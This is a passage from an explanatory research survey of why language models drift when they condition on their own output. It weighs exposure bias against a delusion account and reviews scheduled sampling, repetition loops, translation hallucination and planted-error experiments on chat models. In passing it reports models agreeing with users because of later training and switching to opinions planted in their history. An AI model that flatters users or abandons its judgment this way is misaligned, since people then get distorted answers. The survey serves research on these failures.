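The measure of delusion is the KL divergence between the model's prediction of success and the true distribution. It fell from 1.39 to 0.18 nats, while the share of games the model solved hardly changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. If the measure refers to whole games, the model's predicted success rate fell from roughly 90 percent before the extra training to 45 percent after it, which was still overconfident. It is reasonable that the model got no better at finding the code, because its own games contain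 no information about the code of the next lock. A third model, trained only on random play, solved about 1 game in 2,000, so the first model had learned a good deal from the expert games despite the delusion.

The result fits the delusion account, but it also fits a simpler one. Every expert game ended in success, so a model could have learned that games end in success without inferring anything from the switches it flipped. The original training data also contained no failed attempts, so these were unfamiliar prefixes until the additional training gave the model practice on them. A better test would use experts who sometimes fail. A model that infers the code from its own moves should then predict success more often after moves typical of a successful expert, even when it chose those moves without any information about the code.

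The second experiment in the same paper concerns a related fault, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. In an example game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who pick at random, those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of all winners started with a heart. A model that imitates the winners will therefore usually start with a heart, as if its later picks would be random, although it could win every time by picking three diamonds.

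To test this, they used a Decision Transformer, a model that predicts moves given the result the user wants. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, asked it for wins against an opponent who moved at random, and then trained it twice on its own games. Its average score when it went first, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, rose from 0.71 to 0.83. The hidden variable is the skill of the player the model is imitating, and the mistake concerns the model's future moves rather than its past ones. The improvement therefore shows that training on its own games helps a model play better, but gives little evidence about whether it misreads its past moves.

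### From gambling machines to text

The bandit experiments show that a learner with a perfect model of its expert can still mistake its own actions for evidence about the hidden variable, so in principle exposure bias can't fully explain drift. They don't show whether language models make the same mistake. The learners that made it most clearly were built to apply Bayes' rule, whereas a language model has to learn any such inference from text, and may learn it only roughly or only for some kinds of hidden variable.

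These tasks were also designed so that the hidden variable matters a great deal and the learner has few other clues to it. A language model's prompt usually contains far more clues, and bandit experiments can't show how often there are enough to make the delusion negligible. The learners also had no equivalent of a chat assistant's later training with markers for who wrote each message.

Feedback is scarcer in text as well. The gambling machine responds to every pull, so the learner keeps receiving evidence against a wrong belief, whereas a model may write a page about Maxwell before anyone objects. Counterfactual teaching would need a teacher who knows who wrote the paper and can supply the words that should follow the model's wrong guess, perhaps "no, that was Faraday". Doing this for every fact a model might have to guess would take an enormous amount of work.

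Latching also works differently in text than in the bandit. The bandit expert makes a fresh choice in each round, so every repeated pull counts as new evidence. Someone who has named Maxwell as the author will keep naming him for the rest of the page, whether or not the name is right. So in the earlier example, the first "Maxwell" raises the probability from 10 to 98 percent, and the next ten mentions should add almost nothing. A delusion about a fact should therefore appear as a single jump. A steady climb is more likely for a trait such as curtness, because each new reply is a partly independent sample of how the person behaves.

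## Measurements and repairs in text generators

Between 2015 and 2022, several groups looked for exposure bias in models that write captions, translations and encyclopaedia articles, and some tried to remove it. They weren't testing for auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own output as if an informed person had written it, but that could often explain the same scores. The models were small by current standards and weren't further trained as chat assistants, so the figures are a poor guide to how much today's systems drift.

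### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling changes the prefixes a model reads in training but not the answers it has to give. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the training program goes through each sentence from left to right:

1. The model reads the prefix so far and gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. The program calculates the loss from the probability of the true next token, as in teacher forcing.
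3. The program flips a weighted coin to decide whether to add the true token or the model's own choice to the prefix, then moves to the next position.

At first the program nearly always keeps the true token, because an untrained model would fill the prefix with nonsense. As training continues, it uses the model's token more and more often. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) notes the practical drawback that the program has to build each mixed prefix one token at a time.

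Bengio and colleagues first tried scheduled sampling on a recurrent network that captions photographs. They measured quality with BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a text shares with human versions. Scheduled sampling raised the score from 28.8 to 30.6, and their entry won a 2015 captioning competition. Replacing true words with random ones also raised it slightly, to 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from practice on damaged prefixes of any kind. A network that always read its own words in training scored only 11.2. On a grammar task, scheduled sampling raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1, but the training set had only 40,000 sentences, so they couldn't tell whether the method had reduced exposure bias or just overfitting.

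Their speech experiment is more revealing. The network hears a recording in short slices and labels the sound in each one. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels, first when the network reads the true earlier labels and then when it reads its own. (The two columns come from different sets of recordings.)

| Labels the network read in training | Errors after true labels | Errors after its own labels |
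|---|---|---|
| Always true | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| True 90 percent of the time, falling to 50 | 19.8 | 42.0 |
| True 25 percent of the time, falling to 0 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| Always its own | 34.6 | 35.8 |

The error rate of the network trained with teacher forcing tripled when it had to rely on its own labels. Bengio and colleagues explain that neighbouring slices usually have the same label, so the network had learned to follow the earlier labels and use the sound too little. The car that brakes when its brake light is on makes the same error.

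The speech task also contains a hidden variable, although Bengio and colleagues don't describe it that way. The true labels came from a program that had the transcript, while the network receives only the sound up to the current slice. A true earlier label therefore carries information about the spoken words that the network couldn't get from the sound, but the network's own label doesn't. Suppose a slice could equally well be a "b" or a "p", and the network outputs "b". It will then assign more probability to further "b" labels, as if the first had come from the transcript. The delusion account therefore also predicts good results after true labels and bad ones after the network's own. The repair fits both accounts too, since the network takes its own labels as input and is given the correct answer each time, as in counterfactual teaching.

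### When the target no longer fits

In the speech task, the correct label for one slice doesn't depend on what the network output for the previous slice, whereas in most text the right next word depends on the words already written. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed that scheduled sampling can therefore teach a model the wrong distribution.

Suppose half the training sentences are "The dog barked" and half are "The cat meowed". During training on "The dog barked", scheduled sampling may replace "dog" in the prefix with the model's own choice, "cat". The target is still "barked", so the model is trained to continue "The cat" with "barked". DAgger would use an expert's choice of what should follow "The cat", but scheduled sampling has no expert, so it keeps the old target.

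If the program keeps the true noun half the time, then half of the "The dog" prefixes are original and "barked" always follows. In the other half, the model drew the noun at random, so the target is equally likely to be "barked" or "meowed". The model therefore minimizes its loss by giving "barked" a probability of 75 percent. When it writes on its own, a quarter of its sentences will pair an animal with the wrong sound. This mistake never occurs in the training text, and ideal teacher forcing would not have taught it to the model.

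Huszár's general result for two symbols has the same form. Let k be the probability of keeping the true first symbol. If the model draws first symbols as often as they occur in the data, the best prediction for the second is

k × P(second | first) + (1 − k) × P(second)

When k reaches zero, only the second term remains, and the model learns how common each word is at each position, regardless of the words before it. An objective is consistent if minimising it recovers the true distribution, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Scheduled sampling is inconsistent whenever k is below 1. Huszár accepts that a model trained this way may recover from its mistakes more easily, since its predictions depend less on them. He speculates that the method won the captioning competition because training stopped well short of the optimum, at a point where the model happened to work well. The photograph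 may also have helped, because it constrains the caption even when the previous word is wrong.

Discounting the prefix is sometimes correct. Suppose a catalogue contains the entries "Maxwell, 1865" and "Faraday, 1832" equally often, and a model has to complete an entry without any information about the paper. If it generates "Maxwell", both years are still equally likely, because the generated name has no effect on when the paper appeared. Scheduled sampling with k at zero would train the model to give both years equal probability, since each prefix would contain a randomly drawn name and each target would be the real paper's year. The objective is inconsistent, but it gives the correct prediction for an intervention when the next token depends only on a hidden fact. However, nothing in the prefix marks which names the model generated, so the model would also learn to ignore a name supplied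 by a librarian.

Huszár thought bad samples came from a poor fit combined with the wrong penalty. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(P‖Q), which heavily penalises a model for missing something people write, but much less for inventing something they don't. A model too simple to fit recipes and contracts separately may therefore spread its probability over mixtures of the two. Minimising KL(Q‖P) instead would penalise the mixtures, but might lead the model to write only recipes. In his view, replacing tokens in the prefix fixes neither the fit nor the penalty. Teacher forcing remained in common use, which *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation* (2023) attributes to faster convergence and more stable training.

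### Exposure bias as poor generalisation

Schmidt also questioned whether the prefixes were to blame. He described exposure bias as a failure to generalise by some standard other than likelihood, usually an unstated one. Giving probability to a sensible sentence that isn't in the test set raises a model's test loss exactly as much as giving the same probability to gibberish. Researchers who complain about exposure bias want the loss to differ between the two. Schmidt argued that many of the proposed remedies are really regularisation, which makes training harder so that the model memorises less.

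Schmidt trained recurrent networks on 900,000 sentences from books and tested them on another 100,000. For an ordinary language model, the average loss per sentence was 47.65 in training and 53.01 in the test. When scheduled sampling replaced 1 percent of the true words, the training loss rose to 48.08 and the test loss fell to 52.90, as expected from regularisation. Replacing more words didn't help. In a second type of network, which also draws a random code for the whole sentence, the test loss was 52.66 without replacements, 52.60 with 1 percent and 52.89 with 10 percent. Schmidt's own method chooses the training words by combining the model's probabilities with closeness in meaning to the true word. Its test loss was slightly lower, at 52.54.

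These differences in loss are tiny, and all were measured on true prefixes, so they don't show whether any of the networks got better at continuing its own text. Schmidt also assumes that a model has enough capacity to match the training distribution. This assumption matters because Rohatgi and colleagues found in 2025 that the length penalty returns when no available model fits exactly. Better generalisation also wouldn't remove a delusion.

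*Autoregressive Text Generation Beyond Feedback Loops* (2019) comes closer to the delusion account. It summarises exposure bias as "overconfident conditioning" on the model's predictions, and adds that the strength of the bias depends on how informative those predictions are, given the rest of the context. Ortega and colleagues make a similar point about hidden variables, which do little harm when the context already reveals them. But the experiments couldn't separate overconfidence about a fact from reasonable consistency within a sentence, because they used short sentences generated without a prompt, which left no outside fact for the model to get wrong.

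### Swapping in a real prefix

A more direct test is to replace the model's own prefix with a real one and see whether the model writes better. He, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the other half for comparison. The model received the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens that was either the article's own text or the model's continuation. It then wrote 20 more tokens.

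If exposure bias compounds, a model should write better text after a real prefix than after one it generated, and the advantage should grow with the prefix's length. The ratio of the two BLEU scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, with no trend. A related measure of diversity rose slightly, from 1.002 after 20 tokens to 1.010 after 100. He and colleagues also paid people to rate the continuations from 0 to 5. After 60-token prefixes, quality averaged 3.61 with real text and 3.59 with the model's text. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted the prefix averaged 3.93 and 3.80, and this gap was about the same after 20-token prefixes.

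BLEU doesn't measure whether a continuation follows from its prefix, so He and colleagues added a second test in which the correct next-word probabilities were known. They generated a collection of text with one trained network and trained a smaller network to imitate it, so they could compare the two networks' probabilities after any prefix. The smaller network's predictions were at most about 3 percent further from the larger network's after prefixes the smaller one had generated than after prefixes from the larger one, and the difference didn't grow with prefix length.

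The tests could detect damage when it was large. Shuffling the words of a real prefix increased the distance between the model's predictions and the author's by almost 90 percent. But the effect of shuffling on BLEU faded as the model generated more text, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. They suggest that the model's own prefixes differ too little from real ones to matter, and that self-recovery stops the damage from building up. They also argue that likelihood training should make a model most accurate on the prefixes it generates often, since those prefixes were common in training.

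Low exposure bias doesn't guarantee good text. A model that ignored its prefix entirely would pass these tests, as He and colleagues point out. They also tested ScratchGAN, a generator trained without teacher forcing. It mostly did better on its own prefixes than on real ones, but its text was worse than that of ordinary models.

### Error that perplexity misses

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from WikiText-103 and had it continue each one up to a length of 512. A second copy of GPT-2, further trained on WikiText-103, served as a stand-in for an ideal writer. At each step, they measured the error as the difference between the two models' log probabilities. They then compared the total error with what it would have been if the error at each step had stayed at its average for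 human-written prefixes. The table shows the excess and a measure of repetition, on which human text scores 0.03.

| How the program chose each token | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeping the five best partial texts) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Always the most likely token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the top 94 percent of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
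| Sampling from the 100 most likely tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so Arora and colleagues describe the total error as growing nearly quadratically. An excess of 70 percent is still far below the theoretical worst case. It means 1.7 times the error expected without compounding, while the quadratic bound for 500 tokens allows 500 times that error.

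Perplexity, the usual score for a language model, is calculated from its average loss on human text. Arora and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per step on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per step when the model wrote freely. The first correlation is high almost by definition, because the two quantities differ only by a constant. The second supports their argument that a model with good perplexity can still build up errors as it writes. For instance, this version of GPT-2 has a reasonable perplexity on Wikipedia text but falls into loops when the program always takes the most likely token.

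They also argue that exposure bias causes the poor text. Changing how the program picks tokens doesn't change the model's error on human prefixes, so any difference between rows of the table must come from the prefixes that the model writes. But as in the earlier weather log example, always taking the most likely token can make even a perfect model repeat itself forever. The result at temperature 1.2 is also odd, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which should make the prefixes less familiar and the excess larger. Instead the excess fell, perhaps because the text was better, or because two copies of GPT-2 make similar predictions after strange text.

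### Why the measurements disagree

Text length explains some of the disagreement. The experiments by He and colleagues stopped at prefixes of 100 tokens, while the other experiment used texts of up to 500. If the 39 percent excess for plain sampling built up steadily over 500 tokens, it would be about 8 percent over the first 100. That is still more than the 1 to 3 percent that He and colleagues found, so other differences between the experiments must matter too.

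The experiments used different measures. He and colleagues used distances with an upper limit, so no single prediction could add much. The log ratios in the GPT-2 experiment have no such limit, so a few tokens to which the model gave almost no probability can dominate the average. The standards of comparison also differ. In the experiment with two networks, the larger one generated the smaller one's training text, but neither copy of GPT-2 generated the other's. The copy used as the ideal reference was also trained by teacher forcing, so its probabilities after a looping paragraph may be no better than those of the model it was used to evaluate.

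The best-known figures also come from different ways of choosing tokens. He and colleagues mostly used plain sampling, while the worst results for GPT-2 came from beam search and from always taking the most likely token. So the evidence is consistent with little exposure bias in short sampled passages and a good deal in long ones, especially when the program avoids unlikely tokens, but it doesn't establish how quickly the damage grows. Kim and colleagues (2026) studied repeated answers to a question and found an early shift that then settled, which is closer to He's result than to steady accumulation.

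People also disagree more about what causes drift than about whether it happens. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), for example, finds a clear decline in human ratings of a likelihood-trained model as its outputs got longer, while the model's accuracy after true prefixes hardly changed with length. It concludes that exposure bias was mainly responsible. But a delusion would produce the same contrast, since true prefixes, unlike the model's own, come from someone who knew the facts.

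The experiments of He and Arora can't detect a delusion. Both test whether a model continues a given prefix as a reference writer would. If the prefix contains the model's guess that Maxwell wrote a paper, the reference writer also continues with Maxwell, so a model that treats the guess as a fact gets a perfect score. One of He and colleagues' samples begins with Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam. After its own prefix, the model wrote that Headlam flew "both jet aircraft and Mitsubishi A6M Zero fighters". The sentence is fluent, and neither BLEU nor the comparison of probabilities tests whether it is true.

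### Hallucination in translation

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained transformers to translate German medical texts into English, then tested them on law, computing, film subtitles and the Koran. Two bilingual annotators checked the translations against the German and counted one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Hallucinations made up 1 to 2 percent of translations on medical text and 33 to 35 percent on the other subjects.

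One line of a German translation of the Koran tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines". It had apparently translated "nicht" as "not" and then continued the sentence as medical texts often do after "Do not".

Wang and Sennrich gave the model a German sentence with either its correct translation or a random medical sentence of the same length, and recorded the probability of each English token. The model assigned higher probabilities to the correct translation for the first few tokens, but similar probabilities to both texts after that. The German sentence therefore did little to correct a translation that had started wrong.

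Wang and Sennrich then applied Minimum Risk Training, in which the model produces several translations of each training sentence and learns to favour those closest to the human translation. They regard this method as free of exposure bias because the model trains on its own translations. The table shows the percentage of translations outside medicine that were hallucinations, for the better of their two baseline models. The beam size is the number of partial translations the program keeps while it searches for the most probable translation.

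| Beam size | Teacher forcing only | With Minimum Risk Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 24 |
| 4 | 33 | 26 |
| 50 | 39 | 32 |

Larger beams did worse because they kept more translations with an improbable start. A hallucination could then overtake the correct translation, since its later tokens were just as probable. Minimum Risk Training reduced hallucinations at every beam size, but most remained. On medical text, BLEU barely changed (58.9 before and 58.8 after). Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias partly causes hallucinations, and that its importance depends heavily on the data. The drop in hallucinations may not come only from reducing exposure bias, because Minimum Risk Training also directly rewards similarity to the human translation.

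The delusion account also explains much of this. Human translators understood the German, so in the training data "Do not" was good evidence of what the source meant. A model that can barely interpret the source but treats its own "Do not" as a translator's would become confident without good reason. It would go wrong less often on medical text, where it can interpret the source well enough not to need that evidence. The repair fits both accounts, as on-policy training generally does. However, the model had the German source and couldn't interpret it well. A model that was better at German wouldn't have had to guess, so poor accuracy on unfamiliar input must be at least part of the cause.

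### Repetition loops

The most visible form of drift in these models is the loop. In one GPT-2 sample from Arora and colleagues, the prompt describes a captain who tried to break a naval blockade on 23 December and failed. With the most likely token chosen at every step, the model wrote that the British and the Americans broke the blockade on 23 December, then kept repeating the sentence.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, identified mistakes in the text that precedes GPT-2's loops and examined the network's internal states to see how much those mistakes mattered. They conclude that exposure bias is probably part of the cause of the loops. They also studied how a loop reinforces itself and amplifies an early mistake. He and colleagues saw models recover instead, but they used shuffled words, which give a model no phrase to repeat.

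The delusion account also predicts that a sentence becomes more likely to repeat with each repetition. Suppose one text in 1,000 comes from a source that repeats its last sentence 95 percent of the time, such as a chant or a faulty web page, while other texts do so 1 percent of the time. A perfect model first gives a repeat a probability of about 1 percent. After one repeat the probability is 9 percent, after two it is 86 percent, and after three or more it is 95 percent.

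So the curve can rise even if the model is accurate, but the loop may need an inaccurate model to start. In this example, a perfect model that always took the most likely token would never write the first repeat, because that repeat has a probability of only 1 percent. With plain sampling, the model would loop only as often as the training texts do. Something else has to produce the first repeats, plausibly the mistakes that Chiang and Chen found before the loops. Exposure bias could then start a loop that inference about the source keeps going.

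Copying could also keep the loop going without any inference about the writer. To separate copying from inference, an experimenter could keep the repeated words the same and change what they imply about their source, for example by stating in the prompt that a faulty printer produced the first three copies and that a careful writer will continue from there. The repetition should then stop if the model infers a repetitive author, but continue if it only copies.

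## Experiments that plant mistakes in a language model's history

GPT-2 and the translation models continued a passage or translated a sentence, but a chat assistant holds a conversation. Each of its replies is added to the context, which is everything the model reads before it writes the next token. Long conversations go wrong too, and some researchers have measured how often. Since 2025, several groups have deliberately put mistakes into the context to see what the model does next.

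### Long conversations

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete requests, such as programming tasks and arithmetic problems, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user wants to know how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies the production rate, the target and the melting rate one at a time. Fifteen models attempted each request ten times in each format, which gave more than 200,000 conversations.

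Average scores fell by 39 percent when the request arrived in pieces. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept 95 percent of their original score, so splitting the request had lost little information. The models' best runs were only slightly worse than with the original request, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same request more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it too heavily. Two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, did no better than the rest.

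Both accounts could explain the errors of a model that answers "3 hours" before the user mentions that snowballs melt. If the model treats its own figure as an informed person's, as the delusion account holds, it will give too little weight to what the user says next. The exposure-bias account also predicts errors, because people rarely solve a problem before they have heard all of it, so a conversation with a premature answer is unlike the text the model was trained on.

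In a variant that comes closer to a test, the user repeats everything in a single message after the last piece, so nothing about the request remains hidden. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received all the pieces at once with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini rose from 50.4 to 66.5, compared with 84.4. The repetition recovered about half of the loss, but it should have recovered nearly all of it if delusion were the only cause. The other half could come from poor accuracy on a muddled history, the length of the conversation, or copying earlier attempts.

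Changes in a model's character are just as hard to interpret. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied real programming sessions donated by volunteers. They copied a session up to a certain point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. For example, a model may reply that it has no preferences when asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat, but just answer "Python" after hours of debugging. Another model rated the replies from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant).

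With one long session as the history, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than with meaningless filler of the same length. The shift was often there at the earliest point measured and didn't build up steadily. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects caused a similar shift. An early shift that then levels off is compatible with the delusion account, since a few replies can be enough to settle what kind of author is writing. But the session came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so for most of the 23 models, the replies in the history were written by another model.

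Drift may also have other causes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes attention decay, in which the original instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. The topic may matter too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that, in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near their usual character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

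A strong correlation between early and late mistakes wouldn't show that the early ones cause the late ones. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with mistakes in 1 percent of turns, half are hard, with mistakes in 20 percent, and no mistake affects any later turn. The chance of a mistake is then about 9.5 percent after a correct turn and 19 percent after a mistaken one, because mistaken turns come mostly from hard problems. To measure the effect of the mistake itself, an experimenter has to insert it regardless of whether the problem is hard or easy.

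### A running sum with planted errors

Before these experiments, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) had described how one false statement leads to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites that work and studies a similar effect in a task so simple that every step has one correct answer.

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In each turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 88 after the first word and 57 after the second. The model only has to carry out the plan given by the user's words, using knowledge that is all in the prompt.

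Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open models, Qwen3 from Alibaba and Gemma 3 from Google. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5 percent per turn could produce that result. To see whether the rate was rising, the researchers scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as the task went on.

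The model's accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more and more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these two explanations with planted histories, in which the experimenter writes text and presents it as the model's own earlier output. They replaced the model's earlier totals with new ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

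- **Context length.** After a history with no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1. Longer contexts therefore do some harm even if everything in them is correct.
- **Self-conditioning.** As the share of planted errors increased, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Self-conditioning is the name Sinha and colleagues give to this additional loss.

Suppose a model scores 98 percent at turn 1, 90 percent at turn 100 after a correct history, and 60 percent at turn 100 after a flawed one. Context length would then account for 8 points of the loss and self-conditioning for 30.

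Larger models lost less accuracy as the context grew. When the history contained no errors, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, and Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning, if anything, increased with size.

This favours the delusion account, since exposure bias should shrink as models fit their training text better. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to a drift in personality, towards "a personality that makes errors". The hidden variable would be how careful the person keeping the total is. Suppose 95 percent of people make a mistake in 1 percent of turns and the other 5 percent make one in 40 percent of turns. A perfect predictor starts with about a 3 percent chance of a mistake. After three mistakes in ten turns, the person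 is almost certainly careless, and the predicted chance of another mistake rises to about 40 percent. A larger model should come closer to this perfect predictor, so its accuracy should suffer more from a flawed history.

However, the evidence from scale has two weaknesses. A larger model may fit ordinary text better without having seen many error-filled sums that run to a hundred turns, so these histories could be unfamiliar to models of any size. Larger models are also better at picking up patterns from examples in their context, so they might reproduce the mistakes in a history more faithfully without inferring anything about who wrote it.

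The models had little trouble looking up a number or adding two numbers when either was the whole task. They struggled to keep the total, which requires a model to read back what it wrote. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later study of the same Qwen3 models, found that inserting blocks of text did far more harm to a counter that the model wrote and read back at every step than to the processing within each step.

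Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write out their working before each answer, showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to answer correctly rather than produce the most likely continuation. The program also deletes the working from earlier turns, which may help the model start afresh. The researchers read the working and found that it didn't refer to the earlier answers. Both accounts can explain why thinking helped, because a model that ignores its earlier answers can't treat them as evidence or be confused by their unfamiliarity.

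Another remedy was to remove older turns from the context. This improved accuracy in a model without thinking, but it works only for tasks that don't need those turns. Asking models to recheck the total gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed runs by AI agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of actions. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 48 percent of failures in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33 percent in WebShop (online shopping) and 20 percent in GAIA (questions for a general assistant). They based these figures on other researchers' notes on the failures, so the figures have the same limits as the conversation studies.

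### Wrong drafts

Thinking gave much less protection when the prompt told the model to examine the mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. They tested 11 models on 8 tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. For each task, the wrong solutions were real attempts by three of the stronger open models, and the problems were ones that those models solved only some of the time.

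Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy typically falls by 10 to 20 percent, an effect they call contextual drag. The drop was smaller for the leading commercial models. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5 to 81.7 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2 to 90.4 percent.

The losses were larger in the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to combine four whole numbers into 24. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that three pairs of models solved. The two models in each pair are from the same family.

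| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | 75.4 | 46.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 |

The two models in each pair did about equally well without a draft, but the larger model's performance fell less when it saw a wrong draft. Exposure bias would predict this benefit from size, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that size doesn't substantially alleviate the problem. Qwen3 models with thinking avoided the drop in the running sum but not in these puzzles, probably because they could ignore the earlier totals in the sum, whereas the puzzle instructions made them read the drafts.

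The puzzles also show how a draft influences a model's solution. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the tips and operations where branches meet. The distance between two solutions is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. For the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, a wrong draft might be (7 + 8/8) × 4, which makes 32. Changing one operation gives (7 − 8/8) × 4, which makes 24. After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions that were closer to it than the ones they wrote without a draft. This similarity isn't always harmful, since a correct solution can be one change away from a wrong draft, but it shows that the draft affected how the models approached the problem.

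Cheng and colleagues then stated in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned the models against copying it. Large losses remained on every benchmark in this comparison except the test of general knowledge. This is a problem for the simplest version of the delusion account. If a model relies on a draft because a competent person seems to have written it, being told that the draft is wrong should remove that reason. It would strengthen any inference that the author is a poor solver, but general incompetence wouldn't explain why the new solutions resemble the draft. Copying would explain the resemblance, and so would the fact that people often revise a first attempt instead of starting again.

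When they correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the two Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft. This comparison favours the models because it leaves out the runs in which they failed to notice the mistake.

In another test, GPT-OSS-20B received its own solution from the previous round, right or wrong, as the draft for the next. Its accuracy fell over the rounds, while a majority vote over independent attempts became steadily more accurate. A model's own drafts can therefore harm its accuracy, as drafts by other models can.

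Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 problems with correct drafts and 40,000 with wrong ones. In the training examples, the solutions reused correct drafts and started from scratch after wrong ones. On ten hard competition problems from 2024, training raised accuracy after a wrong draft from 17.5 to 40.6 percent. The original model scored 51.9 percent without a draft. On the 2025 problems, accuracy after a wrong draft rose only from 18.8 to 20.7 percent. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. Like a gain from on-policy training, the improvement after wrong drafts is consistent with both explanations.

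### The same mistake from the user and the assistant

Moving a mistake from the assistant's turn to the user's tests how much its supposed source matters. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram et al., 2026) ran this test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one version, the assistant had already given a wrong answer, and in the other, the user suggested it when asking the question. The researchers also planted opinions on controversial claims, each the opposite of the model's usual position.

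| Effect of the planted text | In the assistant's turns | In the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy on problems about shapes | 37% | 39% |
| Loss of accuracy in coding | 36% | 45% |
| Replies that switched to the planted opinion | 28% | 18% |

Without planted text, fewer than 5 percent of replies differed from a model's usual opinion. Exposure bias predicts little difference between the columns, and the delusion account predicts a difference only if a model expects one source to know more than the other. The similar losses on shape problems therefore don't favour either account.

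The comparison also changed more than the label, since in the coding test the assistant had made the mistake in five earlier turns, while the user suggested it only once. Models may also have learned in later training to agree with users, which would add to the losses in the right-hand column. The larger effect of an opinion in the assistant's own turns could come from an inference about the character being played, or from training that rewards consistency.

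Nam and colleagues also tested seven smaller open models on multiple-choice questions, planting a randomly picked wrong option, which the model might not have chosen itself, as the assistant's earlier answer. On difficult science questions with four options, the planted option made up 65 to 94 percent of the models' wrong answers after five planted turns, depending on the model. A model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick it a third of the time. Exposure bias gives no general reason for errors to favour the planted option, so this result fits the delusion account better, though copying would produce the same result.

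Losses also grew with repetition. In three of these models, average losses across six benchmarks ranged from 10 to 42 percent after one planted mistake and from 24 to 62 percent after five. If a model were inferring only a fact, most of the change should come with the first answer, as with repeated mentions of Maxwell. The continued growth is consistent with the model inferring that the assistant always gives the same answer, but also with copying.

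### Narrowing after correct examples

The planted text had an effect even when it wasn't wrong. Nam and colleagues collected 50 replies from each model to open-ended questions, picked one at random and placed it in the context as an earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. They then collected another 50 replies. The table shows the average number of different replies the models gave to questions from PRISM, a collection of real users' prompts.

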